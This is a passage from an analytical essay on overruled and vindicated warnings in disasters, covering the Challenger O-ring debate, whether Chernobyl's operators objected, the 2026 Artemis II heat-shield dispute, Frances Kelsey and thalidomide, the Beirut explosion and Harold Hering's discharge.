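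Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the director of Kennedy all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that they would not have launched if they had. That is easy to say after seven deaths, and Lucas made a similar claim, saying he would have objected had he known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch, although he had known that some people at Thiokol at first recommended against launching below 53°F. Still, the Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have gone ahead, and it was probably right, since a short delay would have been easier than launching during an open dispute with a contractor. Thiokol's executives overruled the engineers and Marshall's managers accepted the result, but the officials with the final say never heard the objection.

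### The flights missing from the chart

The engineers' data had an obvious weakness, which someone on the call pointed out. Soot had also got past an O-ring on an October 1985 flight whose joints were at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had far more soot. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and that he had been trying since October to get more data on how the rings behaved in the cold.

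The managers then compared the damaged flights only with each other. *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout by Cherry, reproduces the plot, which shows seven flights with damage to the joints between segments, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings and the warmest had the second most, so the points form a rough U and temperature seems not to matter. The plot omits flights without damage because people thought they contributed no information. Leaving them out was selection on the outcome, the same mistake Geddes found in studies of fast-growing economies.

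The Commission included the missing flights in its analysis. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, but only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above did, or three of 19 excluding one whose boosters were lost at sea. If the seven damaged flights had been a random selection from the 23 inspected, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 250.

Another possible cause was the leak test that technicians ran on each joint before launch. From early 1984 they tested the joints between segments at a higher air pressure, which blew holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. All four cold flights came after this change. But the Commission's table lists 11 warmer flights at the same test pressure, and only two of those had damage, so the cold still looks like the main difference.

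In a 1989 paper whose introduction Cherry reprints, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, and estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. The 13% figure is uncertain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight.

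If 13% is about right, Challenger had roughly seven chances in eight of surviving the cold. If the shuttle had survived, Boisjoly's warning would have been just as sound, but few people outside Thiokol would know his name. The estimate also shows how unreasonable the demand for proof was. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that even a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of them, which held.

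Edward Tufte, a writer on data graphics, blamed the engineers' charts. Vice's *Could better data design have prevented Challenger* summarises his complaint that they arranged O-ring performance by launch date instead of temperature. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (1996) argue in reply, in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, a lecture that became a journal paper in 2002, that the engineers did not have the temperatures for all the flights and that Tufte confused air temperature with O-ring temperature in his own graph.

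They have a good case for the people in the room, who had about six hours between hearing the forecast and presenting their charts. Their case is weaker for NASA and Thiokol as organisations, which had a year after the 53°F flight to compare damage with temperature across all launches. The Commission found that neither had done so.

### How damage became normal

The best-known explanation is the "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her 1996 book on the launch decision. People gradually come to accept a departure from what they had expected because it has not yet caused a disaster. The O-ring record fits this closely. The designers expected no erosion. When erosion appeared, engineers worked out how much a ring could survive, and later damage then counted as acceptable if it resembled earlier damage. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where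 each survival made people think the next shot was less dangerous.

Vaughan thought that Marshall's managers had followed the rules of a technical culture that required numbers, and had not knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, Thiokol's argument was weak by standards that its own engineers shared. Plenty of testimony supports her account. Boisjoly had no figure for the risk. The 53°F limit was simply the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and after that flight Thiokol had told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

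*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, also defends the managers. It argues that investigators relied on hindsight and ignored favourable evidence, such as a series of full motor firings without a leak. It also argues that the managers sincerely believed the joints were safe, so they had no reason to predict an accident. Alex McCool, who headed the Marshall laboratory responsible for the joint, admitted that nobody had taken the problem as seriously as they should have because the results had been good.

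Boisjoly accepted that he could not quantify the danger, but he thought the managers had reversed the burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, and nobody could show that at 31°F. Mulloy could cite two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed, but they used a test device, not a real joint. Boisjoly also noticed that NASA questioned at length the recommendation to wait, then accepted the recommendation to launch without probing it.

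Vaughan's account and Boisjoly's are mostly compatible. Flights had survived damage for years, which explains why the managers found the risk acceptable, and the reversed burden of proof explains how the engineers, whose warning rested on limited data, lost the argument. Vaughan's picture of people following the rules fits the launch constraint less well. NASA required project managers to report such constraints to the next level up, and the Commission found that Aldrich and Moore had never heard of this one.

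### Was any other warning as serious?

Yudkowsky has used Challenger as an example of hindsight bias, arguing that preventing the disaster would have required "attending to every warning sign which seemed as severe as the O-ring problem", and that people who know the outcome underestimate what this would have cost. *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a 2021 LessWrong post, quotes this passage and rejects it, arguing that there were no other warning signs as severe, that nothing else had made an engineer so angry on the eve of the launch, and that NASA's managers only had to do their jobs.

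Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one for the years before 1986. Ray and Miller warned of catastrophe in 1978, and the shuttle then flew 24 missions without one. Acting on their memos would have meant redesigning the joint before the first flight. The boosters also did not stand out as the greatest danger. The headquarters official who signed the 1983 waiver told the Commission that people in the programme had thought the booster one of their least worrisome components. If that was true, acting on every concern as serious as the O-rings would have been very expensive.

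NASA received another warning on the morning of the launch. Thick ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. The managers told Aldrich's meeting that they could not assure safety. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter, and Aldrich went ahead. The Commission thought he should have taken the ice more seriously but found Rockwell's message ambiguous, and the ice played no part in the accident. The LessWrong post goes too far here, because Petrone, a senior executive at a contractor, had also concluded that the launch was unsafe.

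But the two warnings were not equally clear. Thiokol had recommended in writing that NASA not launch below a stated temperature, and Hardy had said that he would not go against it. Lund had never known Marshall to push back like that, which suggests that a refusal from Thiokol was rare. Heeding it would also have caused little disruption. Michigan Public reports that NASA had already delayed this launch five times, and Thiokol had first asked for only a few more hours. So the LessWrong post is closer to the truth about the night of 27 January. NASA needed only to keep to its practice of not launching over a contractor's objection, not to act on every worry in the programme.

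Neither side has tested its claim against all the serious warnings before all the shuttle flights, including launches that objectors did stop.

### Forty years later

Hindsight can also change people's memory of how certain they were. In a 1996 interview that CBS News' *From the archives* revisits, Ebeling said he had been "absolutely sure" the launch would be a disaster. On the conference call, however, the argument had been that the risk was rising by an unknown amount. His daughter Leslie, who also worked at Thiokol, told Michigan Public in January 2026 that as they drove to work on launch day, he beat his hands on the dashboard and said everyone was going to die. She said he was still trembling when the shuttle cleared the tower, and told her it was not over. Her memory is forty years old, but it suggests that he was certain before the explosion.

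Ebeling felt guilty for thirty years and died in 2016. Boisjoly said in 1987 that he had no regrets, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop the launch. McDonald told the Commission in a closed hearing about the original recommendation, which Marshall's witnesses had left out. Thiokol demoted him but relented after members of Congress threatened its NASA contracts. He then led the redesign of the joint.

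NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch control team. Seventeen years after Challenger, investigators of the Columbia disaster again blamed, in part, organisational barriers that had stifled differences of opinion. Michael Ciannilli, who created a NASA programme to teach the lessons of both accidents, marked the anniversary by saying that staff must feel the agency really welcomes dissent and that dissenters will not suffer for it. He left NASA in 2025, when the agency shed 4,000 workers.

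Russell has been giving talks to NASA's mission managers since April 2025. He tells them that they face the same pressure to launch and that nobody wants to be the one who says "I'm not ready". He most regrets staying silent when the call resumed and Kilminster announced that Thiokol was ready to fly. He wishes he had told the NASA people on the line that there was a dissenting view. That might have been enough to stop the launch. Hardy, who had said that evening that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, later testified that he would not have recommended the launch if he had known that the engineers were still opposed.

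## Chernobyl: whether the operators objected at all

Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, three months after the loss of Challenger. There is hardly any evidence that either of the two operators in the best-known account of that night objected. In that account, they wanted to stop, and the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, bullied them into carrying on, which would make them overruled dissenters, like Boisjoly and Thompson. The well-documented warnings came from reactor specialists, up to ten years earlier.

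### The test and the shutdown button

A nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity supply needs another source of power for its cooling pumps until its diesel generators start. Engineers hoped the turbine could provide it, because a turbine keeps spinning for a while without steam. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 before anyone had shown that this worked. Dyatlov had drawn up the programme for testing it and was in charge on the night of the test. Alexander Akimov supervised the shift, and Leonid Toptunov, who had been in his post for about two months, controlled the reactor.

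The test programme called for a thermal power of at least 700 megawatts (MW). At 00:28, while Toptunov was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped to about 30 MW, around 1% of the maximum. He and his colleagues raised it again by withdrawing control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. By about 1 a.m. the power had reached 200 MW, and they went ahead with the test at that level. At 01:23:04 they shut off the steam to the turbine. Thirty-six seconds later Akimov ordered a shutdown, and an operator, probably Toptunov, pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising fast, and the reactor exploded within about ten seconds of the button being pressed.

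The button sent the raised control rods down into the core, which should have stopped the chain reaction. But each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the descending graphite pushed this water out, the chain reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in.

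With enough rods already partly inserted, this effect did little harm. But xenon, a by-product of the chain reaction, builds up in the fuel after a fall in power and absorbs neutrons, and the operators had raised almost all the rods to compensate. The reactor, a Soviet design called the RBMK, had a second fault. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the cooling water boiled, the chain reaction sped up and boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, the voids being steam bubbles. The surge at the bottom of the core burst some of the fuel channels, more water turned to steam, and the power rose out of control.

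The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group wrote in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, that nobody knows for certain what started the power surge, though it thought the control rods were probably decisive. A Soviet commission, whose 1991 report INSAG-7 reprints, was more definite and concluded that pressing the emergency shutdown button set off the accident. In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the reactor's scientific supervisor, had compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rods fitted.

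### The evidence for a quarrel

*Part 3* of a history on the blog Chernobyl Critical, which translates much of the testimony, traces the story that the operators objected back to an unsourced account in a book by Grigori Medvedev. In the usual telling, Toptunov or Akimov refuses to raise the power after it drops, and Dyatlov threatens him until he gives in. The plant's own guides tell visitors something similar. The 2019 television series *Chernobyl* also shows the two men protesting. In its final episode, a fictional physicist, Ulana Khomyuk, gives the minute-by-minute account of the control room, as Johnston describes in *Chernobyl is magnificent despite its flaws* (2019).

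Akimov and Toptunov both died of radiation sickness within weeks. According to *Part 6* of the same history, Akimov wrote a note to a colleague on the day of the explosion, saying that it happened after the button was pressed and that everyone had acted on Dyatlov's instructions. CPSU Politburo's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), the notes of a Soviet leadership meeting that July, summarises a memo he wrote in hospital. In it he said he was supposed to stop the reactor before the turbine valves closed, but nobody had told him when they would close. These accounts of the note and the memo mention no objection from Akimov, though he had good reason to record one if he had made it.

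Two survivors denied outright that there was a dispute. Sergei Gazin remembered Toptunov working hard to raise the power, under no pressure to do so, and thought that he could not have missed a conflict. Yuri Tregub, a more experienced colleague who stood beside Toptunov and advised him which rods to pull, heard no raised voices or disagreement. Both men were well placed to know, but they were addressing Dyatlov, who was fighting to clear his name. Tregub also had his own reason to deny a quarrel, because he had helped with the step that Toptunov is supposed to have refused.

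Neither man needed to think well of Dyatlov to say this. Tregub told the writer Yuri Scherbak that for the staff "His word was law", and Gennadii Metlenko, who represented the firm running the electrical side of the test, agreed at the trial that people carried out Dyatlov's commands without question. The series' creator, Craig Mazin, calls him a "real bully". RNZ (2019) quotes an operator named Breus, who said his colleagues were afraid of Dyatlov but called him a "high-level professional". The staff probably did fear Dyatlov, but that would explain silence at least as well as it would explain a quarrel.

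People who reject the popular story often cite Boris Stolyarchuk, another survivor from the control room, as saying that nobody quarrelled. He is an imperfect witness for either side, because he also once said of raising the power, "as I understand it, later they argued." The wording suggests he was repeating what others had told him.

The prosecutors' behaviour is better evidence. They had the interrogation records and wanted to convict Dyatlov. Testimony that he had forced a frightened young engineer to break the rules would have been ideal for their case, but they did not use any. The blog's author thinks Toptunov may have worried aloud that he could not manage the difficult job of raising the power. That would give the legend some basis, but he would have been doubting his own skill, not warning about the reactor.

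In his memoir, Dyatlov wrote that it was Akimov who suggested running at 200 MW instead of 700, and that he agreed. In a 1995 article for the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, he wrote that he made the decision himself because 200 MW was enough. Both can be true if Akimov proposed it and Dyatlov approved it. Akimov was dead and could not contradict him, and Dyatlov looked less reckless if a subordinate had suggested the lower power. But Dyatlov also wrote that he was responsible for the increase in power, whoever had ordered it.

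Dyatlov's memory is open to question on another point. He said that he was inspecting other rooms when the power fell and came back at 00:35. At the trial, Gazin, Metlenko and the turbine manager Razim Davletbaev placed him in the control room, and Metlenko remembered him wiping sweat from his forehead. Dyatlov cited the sweat as proof that he had just come from somewhere hotter. Another witness, Grigorii Lisyuk, said that Dyatlov had been out of the room at some point. The majority is probably right that he was there during the drop or immediately afterwards, but none of them testified that he ordered anyone to raise the power, let alone over an objection. He gained little by claiming to be absent, since he said he would have ordered the increase anyway.

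The closest thing to disobedience in these records is an alleged delay in stopping the reactor, rather than a refusal to keep it running. In July 1986 the CPSU Politburo heard that Dyatlov, then in hospital, had accused Toptunov of being too slow to carry out an order to stop it. Dyatlov later defended Toptunov.

The shutdown also does not look like a desperate attempt to prevent disaster. Dyatlov, Metlenko and Davletbaev all described Akimov giving the command at the end of the test, and Dyatlov and Metlenko remembered his tone as calm. Metlenko, who had been watching the turbine slow down, said the command came at 2,500 revolutions a minute and the first rumbling came later, at 2,100. Lisyuk testified instead that the reactor operator first announced that the power was changing dangerously fast and that Akimov then shouted the order. But Lisyuk, an electrician, was on the far side of the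 room and could not say which button he had seen someone press. The recorded alarms also came after the shutdown button was pressed.

An objection might not have saved the reactor. The Soviet commission thought that from about 00:30 nobody could have used the emergency shutdown without damaging the core, although it wanted further studies to confirm this. An operator who refused to continue at 1 a.m. and pressed the shutdown button might therefore have caused the explosion 23 minutes early. An operator would have had a better chance of preventing the accident by refusing to continue when the power fell. At the Leningrad plant, which had the same type of reactor, the rules forbade operators to restore power after an unexpected drop below half. Chernobyl's rules were ambiguous, and Tregub recalled that the drop "didn't worry me at all".

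### What the operators had not been told

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation under Valery Legasov, a senior scientist at the Kurchatov Institute, told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the cause was an "extremely improbable combination of violations" by the operators. The agency's advisory group found this plausible and repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1. The delegation did not mention that the control rods could make matters worse as they entered the core. The Soviet leadership already knew this, because the chairman of its inquiry had told the Politburo in July. He still put the operators' mistakes first, and warned that in an international inspection the reactor would be "ostracized".

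Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, chaired the 1991 commission that overturned this version. He told Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's designers and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give him the data from that night. He found the data among the evidence from the criminal case, kept in a separate room at the Supreme Court because the papers were radioactive. As a plant engineer, he had some reason to side with the operators. But the designers' institutes signed their own report, which INSAG-7 reprints along with his, and he says the two do not differ in principle.

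In 1992 the IAEA group revised several of its charges.

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Revised finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so; it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
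| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but they did not know that this made the shutdown system dangerous |

The last charge is the most important. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and later calculations put the figure at eight just before the test. The operators had no display of this number, and a computer about 50 metres from the control desk needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. They also thought the limit was meant to help them spread the power evenly through the core. Dyatlov had explained in an earlier article in Nuclear Engineering International that the limit was introduced after a 1975 accident at Leningrad, and that no RBMK document warned that with too few rods the emergency system could drive the reactor out of control.

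The advisory group still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". It criticized them most harshly because, when they could not reach 700 MW, they changed the test on the spot and "did not stop and think".

Dyatlov, who had served almost four years in prison, thought INSAG was still protecting the designers in INSAG-7 and felt bound by its first report. In his 1995 article he accepted the facts in the two Soviet reports but attacked INSAG's own commentary. INSAG had suggested that water was boiling near the bottom of the core, which would have made the reactor especially unstable, but he calculated that at 200 MW boiling began right at the top. He saw nothing special in the programme's 700 MW figure, which he had chosen only because he expected to test some safety valves that needed a lot of steam. INSAG thought pressing the button may have contributed to the explosion, but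 he thought it was the cause. He wrote that before anyone pressed it, the reactor was in the state of an atomic bomb without a single warning signal, and he asked how the staff were supposed to find out, "by smell, or touch?"

He is mostly right about what the operators could have known, and INSAG-7 itself supplies much of the evidence. He is less convincing about the missing rods. By his figures, going from 15 rods to eight only slightly raised the effect of steam, which was already far too high. But the number of rods also affected the shutdown. The Soviet commission reported that with 15 rods, the shutdown button slowed the chain reaction a little in the first six seconds, while with seven, it sped the reaction up for the first eight seconds. The criticism that he and his colleagues improvised also stands even if the reactor was badly designed, because people who don't fully understand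 a machine have more reason to keep to the plan or stop.

### Warnings in the files

Other people understood the reactor better. Russian Life (2016) quotes the historian David Marples, who wrote that several Kurchatov Institute scientists were worried about the RBMK in the early 1970s. He added that specialists reportedly found more than thirty design flaws, none of which were corrected before the first reactor entered service. The quotation comes from Marples's introduction to another of Medvedev's books, so it needs independent support, but the official record for later years is similar.

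On 30 November 1975 an accident at the first RBMK, Leningrad Unit 1, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The official cause was a manufacturing defect. The responsible ministry set up a commission the next year, which evidently did not believe that, because it asked for urgent work on the effect of steam and on the emergency system, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted a faster shutdown. According to Dyatlov, its recommendations also included changing the rods. Ten years later the reactors still had the old rods and the slow shutdown. The ministry did not tell the people running other plants what had really happened. Viktor Bryukhanov, Chernobyl's director, told the CPSU Politburo that he had not known about Leningrad when his own plant had a similar accident in 1982.

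In late 1983 physicists starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the effect of the graphite directly. Physicists also found it in Unit 4 at Chernobyl. The teams proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could withdraw completely. The Kurchatov Institute warned that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations, and that a shutdown after a drop in power could speed up the reaction, much as happened in April 1986.

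The chief designer's institute responded to the problem by telling the other plants that it would restrict the withdrawal of control rods, but it never did. *Prelude*, the opening part of the blog history, describes the institute's letter as short on detail and as reassuring as possible. Chernobyl's managers ignored the letter, and the operators never heard about it. The IAEA group found that people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. Another reason, according to Steinberg, is that the Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export its oil and gas, and its factories could make parts for the RBMK more easily than for the safer alternative.

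Dyatlov named two people at the Kurchatov Institute. V. Ivanov had calculated the true effect of steam several years before the accident, but his superiors did not believe him. Vladimir Volkov headed the institute's group on RBMK safety. "Only one person squealed," Dyatlov wrote, and the institute got rid of him with an invalidity pension. Volkov may have predicted the disaster, but the letters that the Soviet commission documents are from 1 and 9 May 1986, after the explosion. He wrote first to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, and then to the country's leaders, blaming the design and not the operators. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that blamed the accident entirely on the staff. Even so, engineers began modifying the other RBMKs within weeks, so the authorities rejected Volkov's explanation in public while acting on much of it.

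Some of those responsible had also given warnings. Nikolai Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, had argued against building so many nuclear plants close to cities, but ministry officials dismissed his concerns as unfounded. In July 1986 the Politburo heard that he had been ignored and that his own reactor was unsafe.

In February 1977 the designers proposed making a set of short rods, which entered the core from below, move in automatically during an emergency shutdown. Most plants never made the change. *Part 6* reports that Unit 4 was due to receive it during the maintenance planned for after the test, and that calculations by Nikolai Karpan, the colleague Akimov had written to, show that it would have prevented the explosion.

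### Where each group belongs

The operators belong in the first cell of the grid's top row, where the danger was real and nobody saw it. Toptunov might have been a silent doubter, and now that he is dead nobody can rule that out. But no document or eyewitness statement discussed here shows that he or Akimov thought the reactor might explode.

The specialists belong two cells to the right, with the Challenger engineers. Their warnings reached people with authority, who went on building and running the reactors. The overruling was less dramatic than at Thiokol, consisting mainly of broken promises and unanswered letters. As with the O-rings, the recorded proposals were for a better design or tighter limits, not for closing the plants. The designers who knew about the rods but did not warn the operators are harder to place. The Soviet commission assumed that these designers had not worked out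 how bad the consequences could be, so they may not count as silent doubters.

In the popular version, a real objection from the files of Moscow institutes is attributed to two men who probably never made it. This differs from selective retelling, because correcting for how often people repeat each kind of story does not help if one of the objections never happened. The television version, in which a tyrant overrules someone who notices the danger and objects, also suggests that a braver operator or a kinder boss would have been enough to prevent the accident. The failure in the control room came earlier, because the people at the controls lacked the information to recognise the danger.

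Retellings of the B-59 crisis similarly turned a conversation between officers into a lone veto. That crisis ended safely, unlike Chernobyl, but popular accounts of both describe a clearer act of defiance than the record supports. Anyone who uses such stories to estimate how often people speak up will probably overestimate it, even after including the cases that ended badly.

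## Warnings that proved wrong, objections that prevailed

Disasters followed the warnings about Challenger and Chernobyl, but not the ones about Artemis II. On 1 April 2026 NASA launched four astronauts around the Moon over the objections of Charles Camarda, a former shuttle astronaut and heat-shield researcher, and they returned safely on 10 April. Camarda had written down his predictions, so they can be compared with the result.

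### The Artemis II heat shield

The base of the Orion crew capsule has a coating called Avcoat, which should char and wear away evenly during re-entry. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight in 2022, chunks broke off instead. NASA's inspector general reported damage in more than 100 places and listed it among the anomalies that "pose significant risks to the safety of the crew" (NASA OIG, 2024).

Wattles reports in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home* that NASA concluded gas had built up inside the heat shield's Avcoat, which was not permeable enough to let it out. By then the next capsule already had its shield, which was even less permeable. NASA kept that shield but changed the route, so that Artemis II would come down more steeply and spend less time at peak heat than Artemis I, which had dipped into the atmosphere, climbed and dipped again.

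Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, argued that this "would do little to prevent spallation" (chunks breaking off). By his reading of NASA's data, 40 to 45% of the medium and large chunks had come off during the first dip, before the climb that NASA blamed. He also criticized the Crack Indication Tool, the software behind the decision. It could not predict how a crack would grow, and engineers had calibrated it on flat samples four to six inches across, although the real shield is curved and 16.5 feet wide.

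He did not expect a disaster, and put the odds of catastrophe between 1 in 20 and 1 in 50, according to *A Manned NASA Rocket Is About to Take Off for the Moon* (Wise, 2026). Ed Pope, a heat-shield engineer who had the same worries, told Scientific American that success was probable but put the risk of a shield failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50 (*NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*).

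NASA answered that a crew aboard Artemis I would have been safe, and that changing how it made the Avcoat would bring new uncertainties. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, conceded that the tool could not predict crack growth. But it had reproduced the conditions that cracked the first shield, and its predictions matched laboratory tests. Olivas had serious doubts until a three-hour meeting at headquarters on 8 January. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said he had called the meeting to gauge dissenting opinions.

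Camarda remembers the same meeting as a setup. He says he had one day with the technical documents and no chance to present his case, and that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. Paul Hill, whose team reviewed the problem, argues in The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* that the outside critics lacked information that his experts had needed weeks to understand. The two men more or less agree on that point. Camarda had asked to join the work in June 2023, but NASA turned him down.

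After splashdown, NASA (2026) reported that the damaged spots were far fewer and much smaller, and in October NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed this. According to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026), the agency counted nine damaged spots, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and credited the new route with the improvement. Geekweek Interia's *NASA* (2026) gives the same counts.

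Camarda's prediction about the route therefore looks wrong. If the losses of the first dip had recurred unchanged, there should have been around forty spots, a rough figure because his percentage covers only the larger chunks. The day before re-entry, Orion's programme manager, Howard Hu, correctly told National Geographic (*Artemis II's last test*) to expect some loss, "but not to the magnitude we saw in Artemis I". NASA is judging its own decision, and its engineers are still testing samples, but neither caveat easily accounts for a fall from 103 to nine.

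### Why a safe landing proves so little

The crew's safe return barely tests Camarda's risk estimate, because his own figures gave them at least a 95% chance of getting home. Suppose that before the flight someone thought it equally likely that the risk was 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. A safe return had a 95% chance under the first figure and a 99.9% chance under the second, so seeing one should lower that person's confidence in the first figure only from 50% to 48.7%. If the risk were really 1 in 20, it would take 59 safe flights in a row before the probability of such a run fell below 5%.

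In the early 1980s, Wattles writes, NASA put the chance of a deadly malfunction on the space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000. The shuttle went on to lose two crews in 135 flights. Even at that rate, there was about a 70% chance that the 24 flights before Challenger would all succeed.

The state of the shield is better evidence about Camarda's warning than the crew's survival. He feared that large pieces would come off, and few pieces did, so his estimate of the danger was probably too high for this flight. It is hard to say by how much, because he had argued that the danger depended on where and when the pieces broke away and how large they were, and a count of spots does not show those things.

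A warning about a 1 in 20 risk can be correct even though the disaster won't happen 19 times out of 20. Judged only by its outcome, Camarda's warning was a false alarm, but Boisjoly's would have been one too if Challenger had survived. Camarda had told Wattles beforehand that he feared a safe flight most, because NASA's leaders would take it as proof that they made decisions well. Olivas disagreed with him about the launch but also worried that when we get lucky, we "convince ourselves we're better than we really are".

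### Launches that waited

Camarda's own shuttle flight, in July 2005, included both an overruled warning and a successful one. He writes that the crew asked NASA to remove a large piece of foam from the fuel tank. NASA estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that the foam would destroy the shuttle and left it on. The foam came off during the launch and, by his account, almost hit the left wing.

Then, in orbit, inspectors found strips of filler sticking out between the heat-resistant tiles. Wise writes that Camarda phoned two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, and one told him the crew needed an emergency spacewalk. Two astronauts went out and fixed the problem. Few people outside the space programme remember this, and nobody knows whether the filler would have done any harm.

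In November 2008, a fragment broke off a valve in the hydrogen system of NASA's shuttle Endeavour during launch. The flight went well, but engineers worried that a fragment might puncture a pipe next time. Discovery, which had the same kind of valve, was due to fly on 12 February 2009. Managers postponed the launch several times, and on 20 February, after a review of nearly fourteen hours, they decided they still did not understand the risk well enough to set a date. Discovery flew safely on 15 March with valves that engineers had inspected more closely. The engineers' concerns prevailed, and the only visible result was a delay of about a month.

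NASA sometimes launched despite objections. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against the next shuttle launch because of foam on the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and the flight ended safely. These cases come from one agency with unusually good records, so they cannot be used to estimate how often objections prevail. But they show that objections at NASA sometimes did, which the Challenger story alone would not suggest.

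### Frances Kelsey's comparison group

Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is famous for a postponement of this kind. In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law then allowed a drug to go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey and her colleagues found the safety data inadequate. Each time Merrell resubmitted, she reached the same conclusion, which restarted the 60 days. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her.

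Frances Kelsey didn't know at first that thalidomide harmed unborn children. Her early doubts were about thin evidence and then, from February 1961, about a British report of nerve damage. She later asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In November 1961, doctors in West Germany, where it had been on sale for four years, linked it to birth defects. Around 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, including a few in the United States, partly because Merrell had given doctors more than two million sample tablets.

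If every other country had been as strict, no one would have found out what thalidomide did, and Kelsey would have been an official who delayed a sleeping pill for a year and a half. Her refusal to approve it became famous because other governments allowed the drug and unintentionally showed what approval would have done. The Discovery engineers had no such comparison.

Her position was also stronger than that of the Thiokol engineers. The company had to prove that the drug was safe, and she needed nobody's agreement to find that it had not. The harm this arrangement does is even harder to see, because patients who go without a useful drug after a mistaken objection rarely learn that it existed. Congress tightened the law in 1962, after the scandal. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the change had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than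 it saved them. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused.

### Beirut: nothing to refuse

Kelsey and the shuttle engineers objected to something that had not happened yet, whereas in Beirut the danger was in carrying on as before. The cargo ship Rhosus arrived in November 2013 with 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which is used in fertiliser and explosives, and never left. In October 2014 the port moved the cargo into Hangar 12, close to crowded neighbourhoods.

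Customs officials wrote at least six letters to judges between 2014 and 2017, asking permission to export the material, sell it or pass it to the army. In a 2021 investigation, Human Rights Watch reported that lawyers considered this the wrong procedure and that customs already had the power to get rid of the cargo. Port, army and security officials also knew about the cargo. In July 2020 the State Security agency warned the president and the prime minister. On 4 August a fire reached the hangar, and the explosion killed more than 200 people.

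Many people noticed the danger here, and several reported it. But the explosion didn't depend on anyone's approval, so an official who refused to take part would have changed nothing. Someone had to take charge of moving the cargo, and each office could treat writing to another office as having done its share. Almost six years without an explosion probably also made the hangar seem less urgent. A story about an officer who refuses to turn a launch key is a poor guide to a case like this, where doing nothing led to disaster.

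### Harold Hering's question

Hero stories also leave out people whom an organisation removes before the critical moment. In 1973 Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force was training to join a nuclear missile crew when he asked how he could know that an order to launch had come from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and, after a board of inquiry and appeals, discharged him. According to the journalist Ron Rosenbaum, who brought the case to wider attention, the Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer.

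Hering had not refused an order or said that he would. The Air Force also had a substantive reason for discharging him, because deterrence depends on an enemy believing that the crews will fire, and an officer who wrongly doubts a valid order could also do great harm. But if missile forces remove people who ask such questions, the crews on duty will be less likely to refuse than officers in general. Others on the course will have learned that asking could get them discharged. Petrov said that anyone else on his shift would have passed the alarm up the chain, and Hering's discharge suggests one way that could come about. It is not known how many officers had the same doubt and kept it to themselves.

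### Picking out the true warnings

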